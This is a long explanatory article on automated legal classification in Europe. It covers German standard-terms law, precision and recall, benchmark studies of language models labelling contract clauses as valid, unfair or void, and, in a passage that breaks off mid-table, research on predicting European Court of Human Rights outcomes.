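# The reliability of automated legal classification in Europe, and how it is regulated

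## What is automated legal classification, and why do its errors matter?

Automated legal classification is the use of a computer program to put a text or a set of facts into a legal category. Such a program, called a legal classifier, might label a clause in an employment contract "void", meaning that the clause breaches the law and has no legal effect. Companies, law firms, public bodies and consumer organisations do this work manually. Braun and Matthes (2024) describe the manual work as laborious in *AGB-DE*, a collection of German consumer contract clauses with lawyers' assessments.

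Some legal classifiers assess contract clauses. Others predict how a court will decide a case, for example whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation, or identify which regulation applies to a product or a company. All of them do, or imitate, what lawyers call subsumption, which means deciding whether given facts or a given clause meet the conditions of a legal rule.

### One clause, step by step

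*LLMs for Legal Subsumption in German Employment Contracts* (Wardas and Matthes, 2025) uses a dataset of clauses labelled valid, unfair or void. One void clause prohibits the "partial or complete assignment and/or pledging of the remuneration to third parties". An employee who assigns wages transfers to someone else, such as a lender, the right to collect them from the employer. Pledging wages means offering that right as security for a debt.

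Two lawyers from a German firm distilled statutes and court rulings into a short rule, called an examination guideline, for this type of clause. Under the guideline, a standard term is void if it generally prohibits the attachment or assignment of the employee's claims. The lawyers cite § 308 No. 9(a) of the German Civil Code and a 1978 judgment of the Federal Court of Justice. Labelling a clause under this one-sentence guideline takes several steps.

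The clause must first be a standard term. The *German Civil Code*, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's official English translation, defines standard terms in § 305 as terms that are "pre-worded for more than two contracts" and that one party, the "user", presents to the other. Terms that the parties negotiated in detail do not count. Employment contracts usually meet this requirement easily. Krause, in a German legal commentary, estimates that well over 90% of employment relationships rest on standard forms.

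Under § 310(4), the law on standard terms applies to employment contracts, with reasonable account taken of the special features of labour law, but not to collective agreements. The same sentence in a collective agreement would therefore not be subject to the test.

§ 308 No. 9(a) becomes relevant only now. Under this provision, a standard term is ineffective if it excludes the assignment of a money claim that the other party has against the user. The employer is the user, the employee is the other party, wages are a money claim, and the clause excludes their assignment. Wages fall under neither of the two exceptions, which cover framework contracts on payment services and company pension benefits, so the clause is ineffective.

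The date of the contract can still reverse that result. No. 9 was added to the Code in 2021 and does not apply to older contracts. Before then, courts weighed the interests of the two sides against each other, according to the official reasons in the government's bill on fair consumer contracts, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für faire Verbraucherverträge* (2021). Deutscher Caritasverband's *Abtretungsverbot nach Abschnitt X Absatz f der Anlage 1 zu den AVR* (2023) is a decision by a commission of Caritas, the Catholic welfare organisation, on its own employment terms. It explains that a blanket ban on assignment is void in employment contracts made on or after 1 October 2021, while the prevailing legal opinion accepts such bans in earlier ones. The commission therefore kept its ban only for the older contracts.

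The clause bans assignment and pledging, but the guideline covers assignment and attachment (the seizure of wages by a creditor through the courts), and § 308 No. 9 covers only assignment. IWW, a German specialist publisher, notes that no employment contract can rule out attachment and that employers often confuse it with assignment. The ban on assignment is enough to make that part of the clause void. A careful lawyer would want a further argument for the pledging part, which the single label "void" leaves out.

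Several of these steps depend on facts outside the clause, such as whether the employer drafted it for repeated use, whether it comes from a collective agreement, and when the parties signed. In their experiments, Wardas and Matthes gave the models instructions, in some runs a set of legal rules, and then only the text of the clause. Calling this clause void therefore means assuming that the contract is ordinary and fairly recent.

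### The law on standard terms

§ 309 of the Civil Code lists terms that are ineffective without any weighing of interests, such as a term that ties a customer to regular deliveries for more than two years. § 308 lists terms that mostly call for a judgement, often because the provision uses words such as "unreasonably long". § 308 No. 9, which covers terms that ban the assignment of money claims, is an exception because it leaves a court nothing to weigh. Terms on neither list fall under the general test in § 307, which makes a standard term ineffective if, contrary to good faith, it unreasonably disadvantages the other party. A term can also fail this test because it is unclear. Under § 305c, a term so unusual that nobody would expect it never becomes part of the contract, and doubts about a term's meaning are resolved against the party using it.

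A program applying these provisions can mechanically compare a contract period with a two-year limit, but it cannot determine whether a disadvantage is unreasonable by that kind of comparison.

Part of the scheme implements an EU law, Directive 93/13/EEC of 1993 on unfair terms in consumer contracts. Under Article 3, a term that the parties did not negotiate individually is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in their rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment. Article 8 lets member states protect consumers more strictly, and the German government relied on it for the 2021 changes. The Directive does not cover employment contracts, but Germany chose to apply its rules on standard terms to them.

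In EU consumer law, an unfair term does not bind the consumer, which brings it close to what German lawyers call void. The German employment dataset uses "unfair" in a milder sense, for clauses that put one side at a significant disadvantage without being clearly void.

A void clause seldom makes the whole contract void. Under § 306, the rest stays in force and statutory rules replace the void clause, unless holding a party to the changed contract would be an unreasonable hardship. Without the ban on assignment, for example, the Code's ordinary rules on assigning claims apply to the employee's wages. Some companies try to set their own replacement rule instead. One term in the AGB-DE collection replaces an ineffective provision with whatever rule comes closest to its economic purpose, and the lawyers who assessed the collection marked that term as potentially void too.

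In *Pannon GSM* (2009), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a national court must examine whether a consumer term is fair, even if neither party asks it to, as soon as it has the necessary legal and factual information. If the court finds the term unfair, it must not apply it unless the consumer objects to its exclusion. A company therefore cannot rely on an unfair term merely because the consumer has not challenged it.

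### A label is an opinion about what a court would hold

A void clause has no effect from the start, even without a judgment. But if the parties disagree about whether a clause is void, only a court can settle the matter, and until it does, any label is an opinion. Braun and Matthes therefore asked five consumer protection lawyers to mark a clause as potentially void if, in the lawyer's view, a consumer living in Germany could successfully challenge it in court. Wardas and Matthes use a similar forecast in their prompts, which describe an unfair clause as one that a court might, with realistic probability, strike down.

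Researchers score a classifier against a reference label, the answer they treat as correct. For contract clauses, this label normally comes from lawyers, so a model that matches it has matched a lawyer's prediction of how a court would rule. Courts will never rule on most of these clauses, and lawyers do not always agree about them. For predicting court cases, the reference label is better in one respect, because researchers can take it from the published decision.

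### How a program reaches a label

The oldest method is to write the rules by hand. For the wage clause, a programmer might have the software flag any sentence in which the German word for "assignment" appears near the word for "excluded". Lee and colleagues (2019) built a rule-based system of this kind to find hazardous clauses in international construction contracts. Anyone can trace why such a program flagged a sentence, but it can fail on wording that nobody foresaw. According to the official reasons for the 2021 bill, the ban in § 308 No. 9 also covers terms that allow assignment only with the debtor's consent, and a rule that looks for "excluded" would miss them.

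Developers train a classifier on clauses that lawyers have labelled. A training procedure adjusts the model's numerical weights until its outputs fit those labels as well as possible. The model then computes which label best fits a new clause. Braun and Matthes trained a support vector machine (an older statistical technique that separates classes of data) and three open language models. Trained classifiers handle varied wording better but need many labelled examples, which are expensive. Collecting and labelling the 3,764 clauses of AGB-DE cost about 110,000 euros.

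Wardas and Matthes raise two further objections to purely statistical methods. First, the model may pick up features that help to predict the label but are legally irrelevant, or even unlawful to consider, such as ethnicity. Second, the model does not update when the law changes. A classifier trained on contracts and rulings from 2020 would have learned the old answer on wage assignment, and its developers would have to correct the examples and retrain it.

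To classify a text with a prompted language model, the user describes the task in ordinary language to a general-purpose model such as GPT-4o and adds the text. Wardas and Matthes told the model to act as a German business lawyer, defined the three labels, and asked for a label with an explanation. In some runs they supplied no law. In others they supplied either the full text of statutes and rulings or the 24 examination guidelines. The guidelines came with an instruction to call a clause void only if it broke one of them, which was meant to override any outdated or mistaken law the model had learned in training. When the law changes, a lawyer can rewrite a guideline in minutes without retraining the model. The explanations are harder to assess. Wardas and Matthes published them but scored only the labels, and they point out that a lawyer needs sound reasons as well as the right result.

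### Counting the errors

Suppose that a model reviews ten clauses, of which four carry the reference label void.

| Clauses | Reference label | Model's label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | void | void | void clause found |
| 4 | void | valid | void clause missed |
| 5, 6 | valid | void | false alarm |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | valid | valid | valid clause passed |

Precision is the share of flagged clauses whose correct label is void. The model flagged five clauses, three of them correctly, so its precision is 3/5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of void clauses that the model flagged. It flagged three of the four, so its recall is 3/4, or 0.75.

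The F1 score combines the two figures as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, which makes the score harder to inflate. A model that flagged all ten clauses would have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.40. The ordinary average of those numbers is 0.70, which would make it look better than the model in the table, but its F1 score is 0.57.

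With more than two labels, researchers compute an F1 score for each label and average the scores. The macro average counts every label equally. The weighted average counts each label by the number of clauses that carry it, so in a dataset of mostly valid clauses it mainly reflects how well the model recognises valid ones. In the employment dataset, 697 of 891 clauses are valid, so a model can get a high weighted score and still do poorly on the void clauses that a reviewer is looking for.

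### Who bears a wrong label

The F1 formula gives equal weight to a missed void clause and a false alarm, but the people affected have no reason to do so. If clause 4 in the table were the ban on assigning wages, an employee told that the ban is valid might give up a loan that the wages could have secured. Consumers can lose more. According to the reasons for the 2021 bill, they often avoid suing companies even when their prospects are good, and firms have emerged that buy such claims or collect them on the consumers' behalf. Companies responded by writing bans on assignment into their terms. A consumer who wrongly believes the ban is valid may never recover the money.

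The employer is also exposed. It keeps using the clause, and because it uses standard forms, one wrong label affects every contract it signs. Wardas and Matthes mention the risk of expensive lawsuits. They consider missed void clauses the greatest danger for a reviewing lawyer, who may be liable for the oversight, and think it reasonable to accept more false alarms to get fewer misses.

A false alarm does little harm if a lawyer rereads the clause and clears it, although the time this takes grows with the number of flags. Without that review, the company may delete a term it was entitled to keep. For example, one valid clause in AGB-DE leaves goods in the seller's ownership until the buyer has paid in full, and a seller who deletes it loses a protection against customers who do not pay. A customer who refuses to honour a valid term can lose in court. Braun and Matthes removed company names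 from their collection partly because a mistaken public claim that a firm uses void terms could damage its business and create liability.

In other uses of legal classifiers, the harm also depends on the direction of the error. A wrong forecast can persuade someone to abandon a case they would have won, or to pay for one they lose. A company wrongly advised about which regulation applies may breach duties it never knew about, or spend money on duties it does not have.

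Avoiding automation also has drawbacks, because manual review of employment contracts is expensive. Wardas and Matthes expect cheaper tools to make review more accessible to employees, prevent some disputes and reduce the courts' workload. They also envisage law firms using a model to write the first draft of a review, which a lawyer then checks. Some evidence suggests this could work. Martin and colleagues (2024), cited by Braun and Matthes, found that a version of GPT-4 located legal issues in contracts faster, more cheaply and more accurately than junior lawyers.

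The cost argument for automated classification is strongest when a lawyer stays involved and can catch a wrong label. It is weaker for an employee who uses an automatic tool because a lawyer is too expensive. That employee has the most to gain from cheap review, but usually cannot tell when the answer is wrong.

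## How well do models tell valid contract clauses from void ones?

In published tests on German contracts, models have found at least four-fifths of the void clauses only when they also flagged a large share of the valid ones, or when lawyers had first written a list of short rules for what makes a clause void. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

### Unfair terms of service

In 2019 Marco Lippi and colleagues presented CLAUDETTE, an early system for detecting clauses in online terms of service that may be unfair under EU consumer law. According to *Text to Trust* (Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2025), Lippi's group labelled 50 agreements by hand and trained several kinds of classifier on them. Simple features, such as which words appear in a clause, often worked better than features drawn from the grammar of the sentence. Researchers still use an enlarged version of the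 data, with 9,414 English clauses, about 11% of them labelled unfair.

Juttu and colleagues gave these clauses to five OpenAI models in batches of five, with a prompt that listed typical signs of unfairness, such as a company's right to change the terms on its own. All five models found about nine in ten of the unfair clauses, but most of the clauses they flagged were not unfair. GPT-4o's precision, the share of flagged clauses that were unfair, was 0.29. The best model was o3-mini, a small reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before it answers), with a precision of 0.43.

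Trained models scored far higher in the same paper. BERT, a small open language model, reached 0.89 for both precision and recall after training on CLAUDETTE clauses. However, the two groups of scores seem to come from test sets with different shares of unfair clauses. GPT-4o's figures are consistent only with a set of about 940 clauses, 103 of them unfair, which is close to the natural share. BERT's figures are consistent only with a set in which about half of the clauses were unfair. Such a set has proportionally far fewer fair clauses that a model could wrongly flag, so the comparison doesn't show whether training a small model works better than prompting a large one.

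The same BERT model flagged 188 of 937 clauses from live websites, about a fifth. Nobody had labelled those clauses, so the run doesn't show how often BERT was right.

### Void terms in German consumer contracts

Void clauses are rarer in AGB-DE, the German collection, where lawyers marked 179 of the 3,764 clauses (4.8%) as potentially void. Braun and Matthes expected this imbalance to cause trouble, so they tested on two versions of the data. The full test set has 755 clauses. For the reduced version, they kept at most 100 clauses for each combination of topic and label, which removed only valid clauses and left 345 for testing. Both test sets contain the same 37 void clauses.

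| Model | Precision (full) | Recall (full) | F1 (full) | Precision (reduced) | Recall (reduced) | F1 (reduced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| BERT (German) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| RoBERTa (multilingual) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 (German) | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
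| GPT-3.5 (prompt only) | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.22 |

BERT achieved the highest F1 score, 0.54, on the reduced set, where it found 21 of the 37 void clauses and wrongly flagged 20 valid ones. On the full set, which has the natural share of void clauses, BERT missed almost three-quarters of them and no model's F1 score exceeded 0.35. Braun and Matthes had tried to prevent this by making an error on a void clause count 100 times as much as an error on a valid one during training.

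The reduced set is easier, but that explains only part of the difference. Braun and Matthes also tested the models trained on the reduced data against the full set, and all except the support vector machine did better than their counterparts trained on everything. The roughly 1,600 additional valid clauses in the full training data had apparently made the models worse at spotting void ones.

GPT-3.5, which was given a prompt but not trained on these data, found 34 of the 37 void clauses. It also flagged 237 of the 308 valid clauses in the reduced set, so a lawyer using it would have had to read 271 of the 345 clauses. Braun and Matthes concede that the comparison between a prompted model and trained ones is uneven, and they think better prompts might reduce the false alarms.

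### Where the models went wrong on consumer clauses

The models struggled with some clauses that lawyers found easy. Liability clauses gave the lawyers little trouble because the law on them is explicit. For example, § 309 No. 7 of the Civil Code does not let a company exclude liability for negligent injury to life, body or health. Yet no model found more than a quarter of the void liability clauses, not even GPT-3.5, which missed only three void clauses in total. The one-quarter figure is rough because only about four void clauses in the test set concern liability. Braun and Matthes plausibly suggest that these clauses are hard because they often combine several inclusions and exclusions in one sentence, so a reader has to work out what remains excluded.

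BERT did better where void clauses repeat a pattern. Most void warranty clauses in the collection end the customer's rights unless the customer reports a defect within a short period, and most void payment clauses impose excessive fees for late payment.

Braun and Matthes conclude that GPT-3.5 more often misinterpreted the clause than got the law wrong. The model also had to explain its labels, and most of the legal problems in its explanations are real ones, but the clause in question does not have them. One explanation was that a shop made customers use their online account to withdraw from a purchase, although the clause explicitly made this optional and described other ways to withdraw. Another was that a clause forced consumers to sue at the seller's local court, although the clause applied only to merchants, for whom such a term is valid. When Braun and Matthes changed the prompt so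 that the model acted for a merchant, it classified the clause as probably valid.

In a third case the model also got the law wrong. The clause reads, in translation, "You bear no costs for the return of the goods". The model's explanation was that consumers may not be charged for returning goods after withdrawing from a purchase. That was true until 2014 for purchases over 40 euros, but under the Code customers now bear these costs. The clause complied even with the outdated rule. Braun and Matthes suspect that the training data contain more texts about the old rule than about the new one.

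### The wording of the question

In a later experiment on the same 755 test clauses, Braun (2025), *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that the phrasing of the question can change the labels considerably. The experiment used GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) and four open models. Braun prompted each model to imagine being a lawyer and answer with a single word, without providing any law or a definition of "void". The table shows how many clauses each model called void under three wordings and, in brackets, how many of those the lawyers had also marked as void.

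| Model | "Void" or "valid"? | Is the clause void? | Do you agree that the clause is void? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 132 (13) | 283 (19) | 234 (16) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 143 (14) | 159 (8) | 331 (17) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 413 (29) | 372 (26) | 607 (33) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 592 (35) | 233 (19) | 155 (12) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 444 (26) | 34 (4) | 83 (4) |

When asked a yes-or-no question, GPT-4o called more than twice as many clauses void, while the smallest model called 34 void, down from 444. In the English tasks of the same study, most models tended to answer "no", even when a change in wording reversed what "no" meant. Braun found that the effect had no consistent direction for the German clauses, so a developer could not correct for it with a single adjustment.

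At most 12% of a model's flags were correct in any column, compared with about 5% if clauses had been flagged at random. These results are poor even for 2024 models, probably in part because the models had to answer in one word and couldn't work through the clause first. A developer building a real tool would not prompt a model this way, but someone using a chatbot to check a gym contract might well do so, and could get a different answer by rewording the question slightly.

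### Employment clauses and three amounts of law

Wardas and Matthes varied how much law they gave the model. They took their clauses from a collection of 1,094 that they had released earlier in *AI-assisted German Employment Contract Review* (2025). Removing duplicates left 891, of which 697 were valid, 82 unfair and 112 void. Void clauses are more than twice as common in this set as in AGB-DE, and that alone makes high precision easier to reach.

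The test covered four models from the top of the German section of a public leaderboard in January 2025, each from a different provider, plus DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that had just been released. Each model labelled every clause under all three conditions: no law in the prompt, full statutes and rulings, and the examination guidelines.

The full texts came from a pool of 12 laws and 29 rulings, and the rulings average about 3,700 words. The 24 guidelines average 27 words each. The prompt contained all of them, so the model had to identify which, if any, applied. The full-text runs excluded DeepSeek-R1 because it was too slow and did not reliably return answers in the required format.

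The table gives precision and recall for the void clauses.

| Model | No law: precision | No law: recall | Full texts: precision | Full texts: recall | Guidelines: precision | Guidelines: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Grok-2 (December 2024) | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
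| Gemini 1.5 Pro (September 2024) | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 0.19 | 0.91 | – | – | 0.51 | 0.98 |

GPT-4o found about 30 of the 112 void clauses without any law in the prompt, about 41 with the full texts, and about 90 with the guidelines. The other three leaderboard models also found most with the guidelines.

The full texts improved precision more than recall, most visibly for Grok-2, whose precision rose from 0.22 to 0.81. One likely reason is that the accompanying instructions allowed models to call a clause void only if this followed from the sources in the prompt, not merely because it seemed harsh. Models still had difficulty finding the relevant passage in thousands of words of court reasoning and applying it to a clause. GPT-4o missed more than 60% of the void clauses even when the prompt included the decisive rulings.

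When given no legal text, DeepSeek-R1 had a higher recall than the other models, at 0.91, but its precision was 0.19 and it recognised only 27% of the valid clauses as valid. Wardas and Matthes suspect a bias towards employees that makes the model more critical of every clause than the other models are. When given the guidelines, it missed almost no void clauses, and about half of the clauses it flagged were void.

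### No model recognised the unfair clauses

All five models performed poorly on the third label, unfair. Their precision on it never exceeded 0.20, and their recall ranged from 0.09 to 0.55. The guidelines and the full texts brought no clear improvement and sometimes made the results worse.

When GPT-4o, given guidelines, labelled one of these clauses unfair, it was right 20% of the time, which is far too low for practical use. Wardas and Matthes write that GPT-4o did worse than random guessing, but that seems too harsh. Since 82 of the 891 clauses are unfair, a clause labelled unfair at random would be unfair about 9% of the time.

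Unfair clauses are hard to classify partly because they lie between valid and void ones, so a model has to get two boundaries right. Wardas and Matthes suggest that lawyers draw these boundaries more from practical experience than from written law, which would explain why supplying the law did not help. The prompts in the two conditions with legal context may have added to the difficulty, because they allowed the model to call a clause unfair if its wording was particularly unusual, a criterion that is not in the definition behind the lawyers' labels.

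When GPT-4o, working with the guidelines, mislabelled a void clause, it called it unfair more often than valid. A lawyer who reads everything the model labels void or unfair would therefore miss fewer void clauses than the recall figures suggest, but would have to read many more valid ones.

### Would the guideline scores hold for new contracts?

The rise in GPT-4o's recall from 0.27 to 0.80 is the most encouraging result in this field, but the way Wardas and Matthes obtained the guidelines inflates it. The two lawyers grouped the void clauses in the dataset by the reason they were void and wrote one guideline for each group. The models then had to label the same clauses, so every void clause in the test had a guideline written to fit it.

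A new contract may contain a clause that is void for a reason none of the 24 guidelines covers. The prompt forbids the model to call such a clause void, so a model that followed its instructions would miss it. The experiment cannot show how often this would happen, because that depends on how many kinds of void clause exist outside the dataset. A fairer test would score the models on different contracts from the ones the lawyers used to write the guidelines.

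The result shows that 2024 models could match a clause to a short rule fairly well when the right rule was on the list. This was still not trivial, since the list contained 24 rules on 14 topics. When GPT-4o had the guidelines, a third of the clauses it called void were not void according to the lawyers.

The full-text condition also gave the models help they would not have in practice. Wardas and Matthes wanted to measure how well a model applies the law, without also measuring how well a search engine finds it. They therefore used the lawyers' annotations to select the sources, so each void clause came with exactly the statutes and rulings that make it void. A working tool would have to find these itself among all German statutes and published rulings, and would sometimes fail. Its recall would therefore probably be lower than the 0.37 to 0.54 measured in the study.

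The precision figures are probably also higher than they would be with a real search. For clauses that were not void, the researchers chose two sources at random, preferably on the same topic. A randomly chosen ruling will often have little to do with the clause, so the model can easily conclude that nothing in the sources makes the clause void. A real search would return the rulings most similar to the clause. In some of these, a court will have struck down a term that differs from the clause only in a detail, and such rulings are the most likely to lead the model to label a valid clause void.

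### Rules that a program learns from examples

Guidelines are expensive because lawyers have to write them, so researchers have tried to generate the instructions automatically. Pauschert (2025) did this for the employment clauses in a master's thesis supervised by Wardas, *Gradient-Free Optimization of Retrieval Augmented Prompts for Legality Classification of Clauses*. A language model repeatedly rewrote the prompt for each topic, such as overtime or termination, and the program kept the versions that scored best. Pauschert hoped that this process would add the necessary legal knowledge from the labelled clauses to the prompts. The resulting prompts improved the detection of void clauses by 45% compared with an expert's prompt, but raised the overall F1 score by only two percentage points. Pauschert suspects that they were fitted too closely to a small dataset with few void clauses.

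Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, keep the original instructions fixed and add a short list of learned rules. They first run a model with only the official policy text and collect its errors on 240 to 480 labelled examples. A second model then proposes rules to correct those errors, but a rule written to fix one error can break answers that were already right. The change in accuracy is the number of errors fixed minus the number of correct answers broken, divided by the number of examples. A rule that fixes ten errors and breaks eight correct answers therefore adds only two correct answers overall.

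To deal with this, their method makes the model check the exceptions in each part of the policy before the violations, and every rule states when it does not apply. The model also names the rule it relied on for each answer, so the program can count the errors each rule fixed and caused. It can then keep the reliable rules, revise those that caused new errors and delete those the model never used.

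Badhe and Tiwari tested the method on two collections of offensive posts and a version of the CLAUDETTE data. It raised the macro F1 score by 4.2 to 11.1 points across the three tasks, compared with using the policy text alone. On the terms of service, the original errors were mainly false alarms. For example, classifiers tend to mistake a lawful description of what a service covers for an unlawful waiver of liability. GPT-3.5 made similar mistakes on the German clauses, and an exception such as "do not apply if the clause concerns only merchants" would have addressed one of them. Unlike the lawyers' guidelines in the employment study, these rules were drawn from training examples and scored on other clauses.

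### Newer models on the employment clauses

Stronger models released since then, up to the autumn of 2025, do not seem to have solved the problem. *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* (Wardas, 2026) compared two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which served as their non-reasoning counterparts. GPT-4.1 came first with a macro F1 score of 0.60, well ahead of both reasoning models. The older GPT-4o had reached 0.62 with guidelines in the 2025 study, although differences in the set-up could account for a gap of that size.

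Wardas also varied how much the models reasoned before answering, and found that more reasoning made their labels worse. He attributes this to the models interpreting vague legal terms so broadly, when they reasoned more, that ordinary clauses seemed objectionable. He rules out poor legal understanding and failure to follow instructions as the main causes. DeepSeek-R1's many false alarms in the earlier test fit his explanation.

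In practice, a lawyer who finds a void clause must also replace it. The new version has to be lawful and should otherwise change as little as possible. To repair the ban on assigning wages, for example, a model should remove the ban without rewriting the rules on when and how the employer pays. Wardas extended the annotations of the employment dataset to test models on this task in *LLMs for Clause Rectification in German Employment Contracts* (2026). He compared four reasoning models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2) with GPT-4.1.

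The reasoning models were less precise than GPT-4.1 at detecting void clauses, but they rewrote them better and kept closer to the original meaning. Among the reasoning models, GPT-5 changed the clauses much more than Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did, though the three models' rewrites were about equally sound legally.

Wardas recommends using one model to detect void clauses and another to rewrite them. The case for this is stronger than it looks from the detection scores alone, because detection errors carry over into the rewriting. If a model wrongly flags a valid clause and then rewrites it competently, the company ends up with a lawful contract that lacks a term it was entitled to keep, and nothing in the new text would show that the term is missing.

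### How do the models compare with lawyers?

Wardas and Matthes did not test any lawyers, so their experiment cannot support their claim that models working from statutes and rulings lag significantly behind human lawyers. The only lawyers involved supplied the reference labels and the guidelines, and they would score 100% by definition against their own labels. A comparison would have required a separate group of lawyers to label the same clauses without seeing the answers, and this group would also have disagreed with some of the reference labels. The models made many errors when measured against those labels, but we don't know how many another lawyer would have made.

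In a 2024 study by Martin and colleagues, reported by Braun and Matthes, a version of GPT-4 reached an F1 score of 0.74 at locating legal issues in contracts, and junior lawyers reached 0.667. The lawyers' score shows how far from perfect trained people can be when they are graded against someone else's answers. It is not directly comparable with the F1 score of 0.73 that GPT-4o reached for void clauses with the guidelines. The lawyers did not work on those clauses, and locating an issue in a contract is a different task from deciding that German law makes a clause void.

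More recent models have outscored people at legal reasoning in German exam cases. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models and a group of people, mostly law students, to write full solutions to 15 new cases. The human participants had two hours per case and could use statutes, legal databases and the internet. Those who worked without AI averaged 50 out of 100 points, and 52% of their solutions passed. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged between 67 and 69 points, and at least 93% of each model's solutions passed. Participants who could use AI tools of their choice averaged 66 points.

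A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the solutions. On a sample of 45, its grades were on average almost identical to those of human graders, who differed widely from one another on the same solution. It agreed less with the human graders on solutions written by models, so the size of the lead is less certain than the ranking. The results for law students also may not hold for practising lawyers.

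Nagl and colleagues also gave the models 531 short yes-or-no questions on core principles of German law, a format closer to labelling a clause. The three leading models answered between 79% and 83% correctly, compared with about half for guessing. In a few cases a model reasoned soundly but still gave the wrong answer, an error a lawyer could catch only by reading the explanation too.

These results make it likely that the models of 2026 apply German law better than those Wardas and Matthes tested. They are weaker evidence of how well the models review contracts. An exam case supplies the relevant facts and contains legal problems for the candidate to find, whereas most clauses in a real contract are harmless. A model that flags problems too readily loses few marks in an exam, but in the clause tests this tendency produced most of the false alarms.

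## How reliable are models that predict the outcome of court cases?

Models given the facts section of a finished judgment have correctly identified the outcome in roughly 80% to 90% of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. When researchers gave the same kinds of model documents written before the judgment, the models were right about two-thirds of the time, which is not much better than answering "violation" in every case. In one other study that used such documents, models were right 75% of the time.

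The European Court of Human Rights sits in Strasbourg and belongs to the Council of Europe, not the EU. It hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights and publishes its judgments online in a fixed structure that programs can process easily. In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) counted at least 27 papers on predicting its decisions.

A judgment describes the procedure, then the facts, then the court's legal reasoning, and ends with the decision. In the usual test, a program receives only the facts section and has to predict whether the court found a violation. In one case, the facts section reports that police officers beat the applicant for several hours and that an examination found concussion. The court found a violation of Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, so the correct label is "violation".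 The label doesn't show whether the judges were unanimous.

### The early results

Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, trained support vector machines to predict whether the court had found a violation in 584 cases on Article 3, Article 6 (fair trial) and Article 8 (private and family life). The court had found a violation in half of the cases, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models used frequent word sequences and clusters of related sequences, and the best combination of these inputs was right in 79% of cases on average. Medvedeva, Üstün and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, consider that score too optimistic because the input still contained some of the court's arguments that referred to the outcome.

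The models predicted the outcome more accurately from the description of the events (76%) than from the section with the legal arguments (62%). Aletras and colleagues saw this as some support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond more to the facts of a case than to legal rules. The comparison is weak, as they partly concede, because 360 of the 584 cases had no separate section with legal arguments.

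In *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019) released a much larger dataset of about 11,500 cases. They trained models on cases up to 2013 and tested them on cases from 2014 to 2018. Standard BERT can process only about 512 word pieces, far fewer than a typical facts section contains, so they built a version that processes each fact separately and then combines the results. This version reached a macro F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for a support vector machine and 0.40 for always giving the same answer.

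Predicting which articles the court would find violated was much harder. The best F1 score was 0.60, and no model exceeded 0.11 on articles with fewer than 50 training examples. Chalkidis and colleagues also replaced names, places and similar details with neutral tags to test whether the models relied on who was involved. The best model's score on the simpler task fell only slightly, to 0.80.

### The court writes the facts with the outcome in view

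Medvedeva and colleagues object that these experiments did not predict anything. The court finalises the facts section when it already knows how it will rule. It may leave out facts that turned out not to matter and give more space to those that support the decision, so the text given to the model already contains information about the outcome. They propose calling this task "classification" and reserving "forecasting" for tests that use only documents written before the decision.

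Aletras and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that the court's account of the facts might be tailored to a preferred outcome, and said they used it only because they had no access to the applications. They also gave reasons to think the effect was limited. The court mostly relies on facts that national courts have already established, it has to present them neutrally, and the parties usually dispute only their legal significance. But the court could still select facts that favour one party, even if both agree that every sentence in its summary is true.

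Medvedeva and colleagues tested the objection by training and testing three types of model twice on the same cases, once with the facts from the final decision and once with those from an earlier document. The court sends this document to the accused government before examining certain complaints in depth. It contains a summary of the facts as the applicant describes them, along with questions for the government. The court does this for roughly 15% to 20% of applications, often years before the judgment, and publishes the documents. The researchers tested each model on one year's decisions after training it on those of previous years. The table gives the macro F1 scores.

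| Year of decision | Support vector machine: final facts | Support vector machine: earlier document | Hierarchical BERT: final facts | Hierarchical BERT: earlier document | LEGAL-BERT: final facts | LEGAL-BERT: earlier document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 2017 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 2018 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
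| 2019 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2020 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

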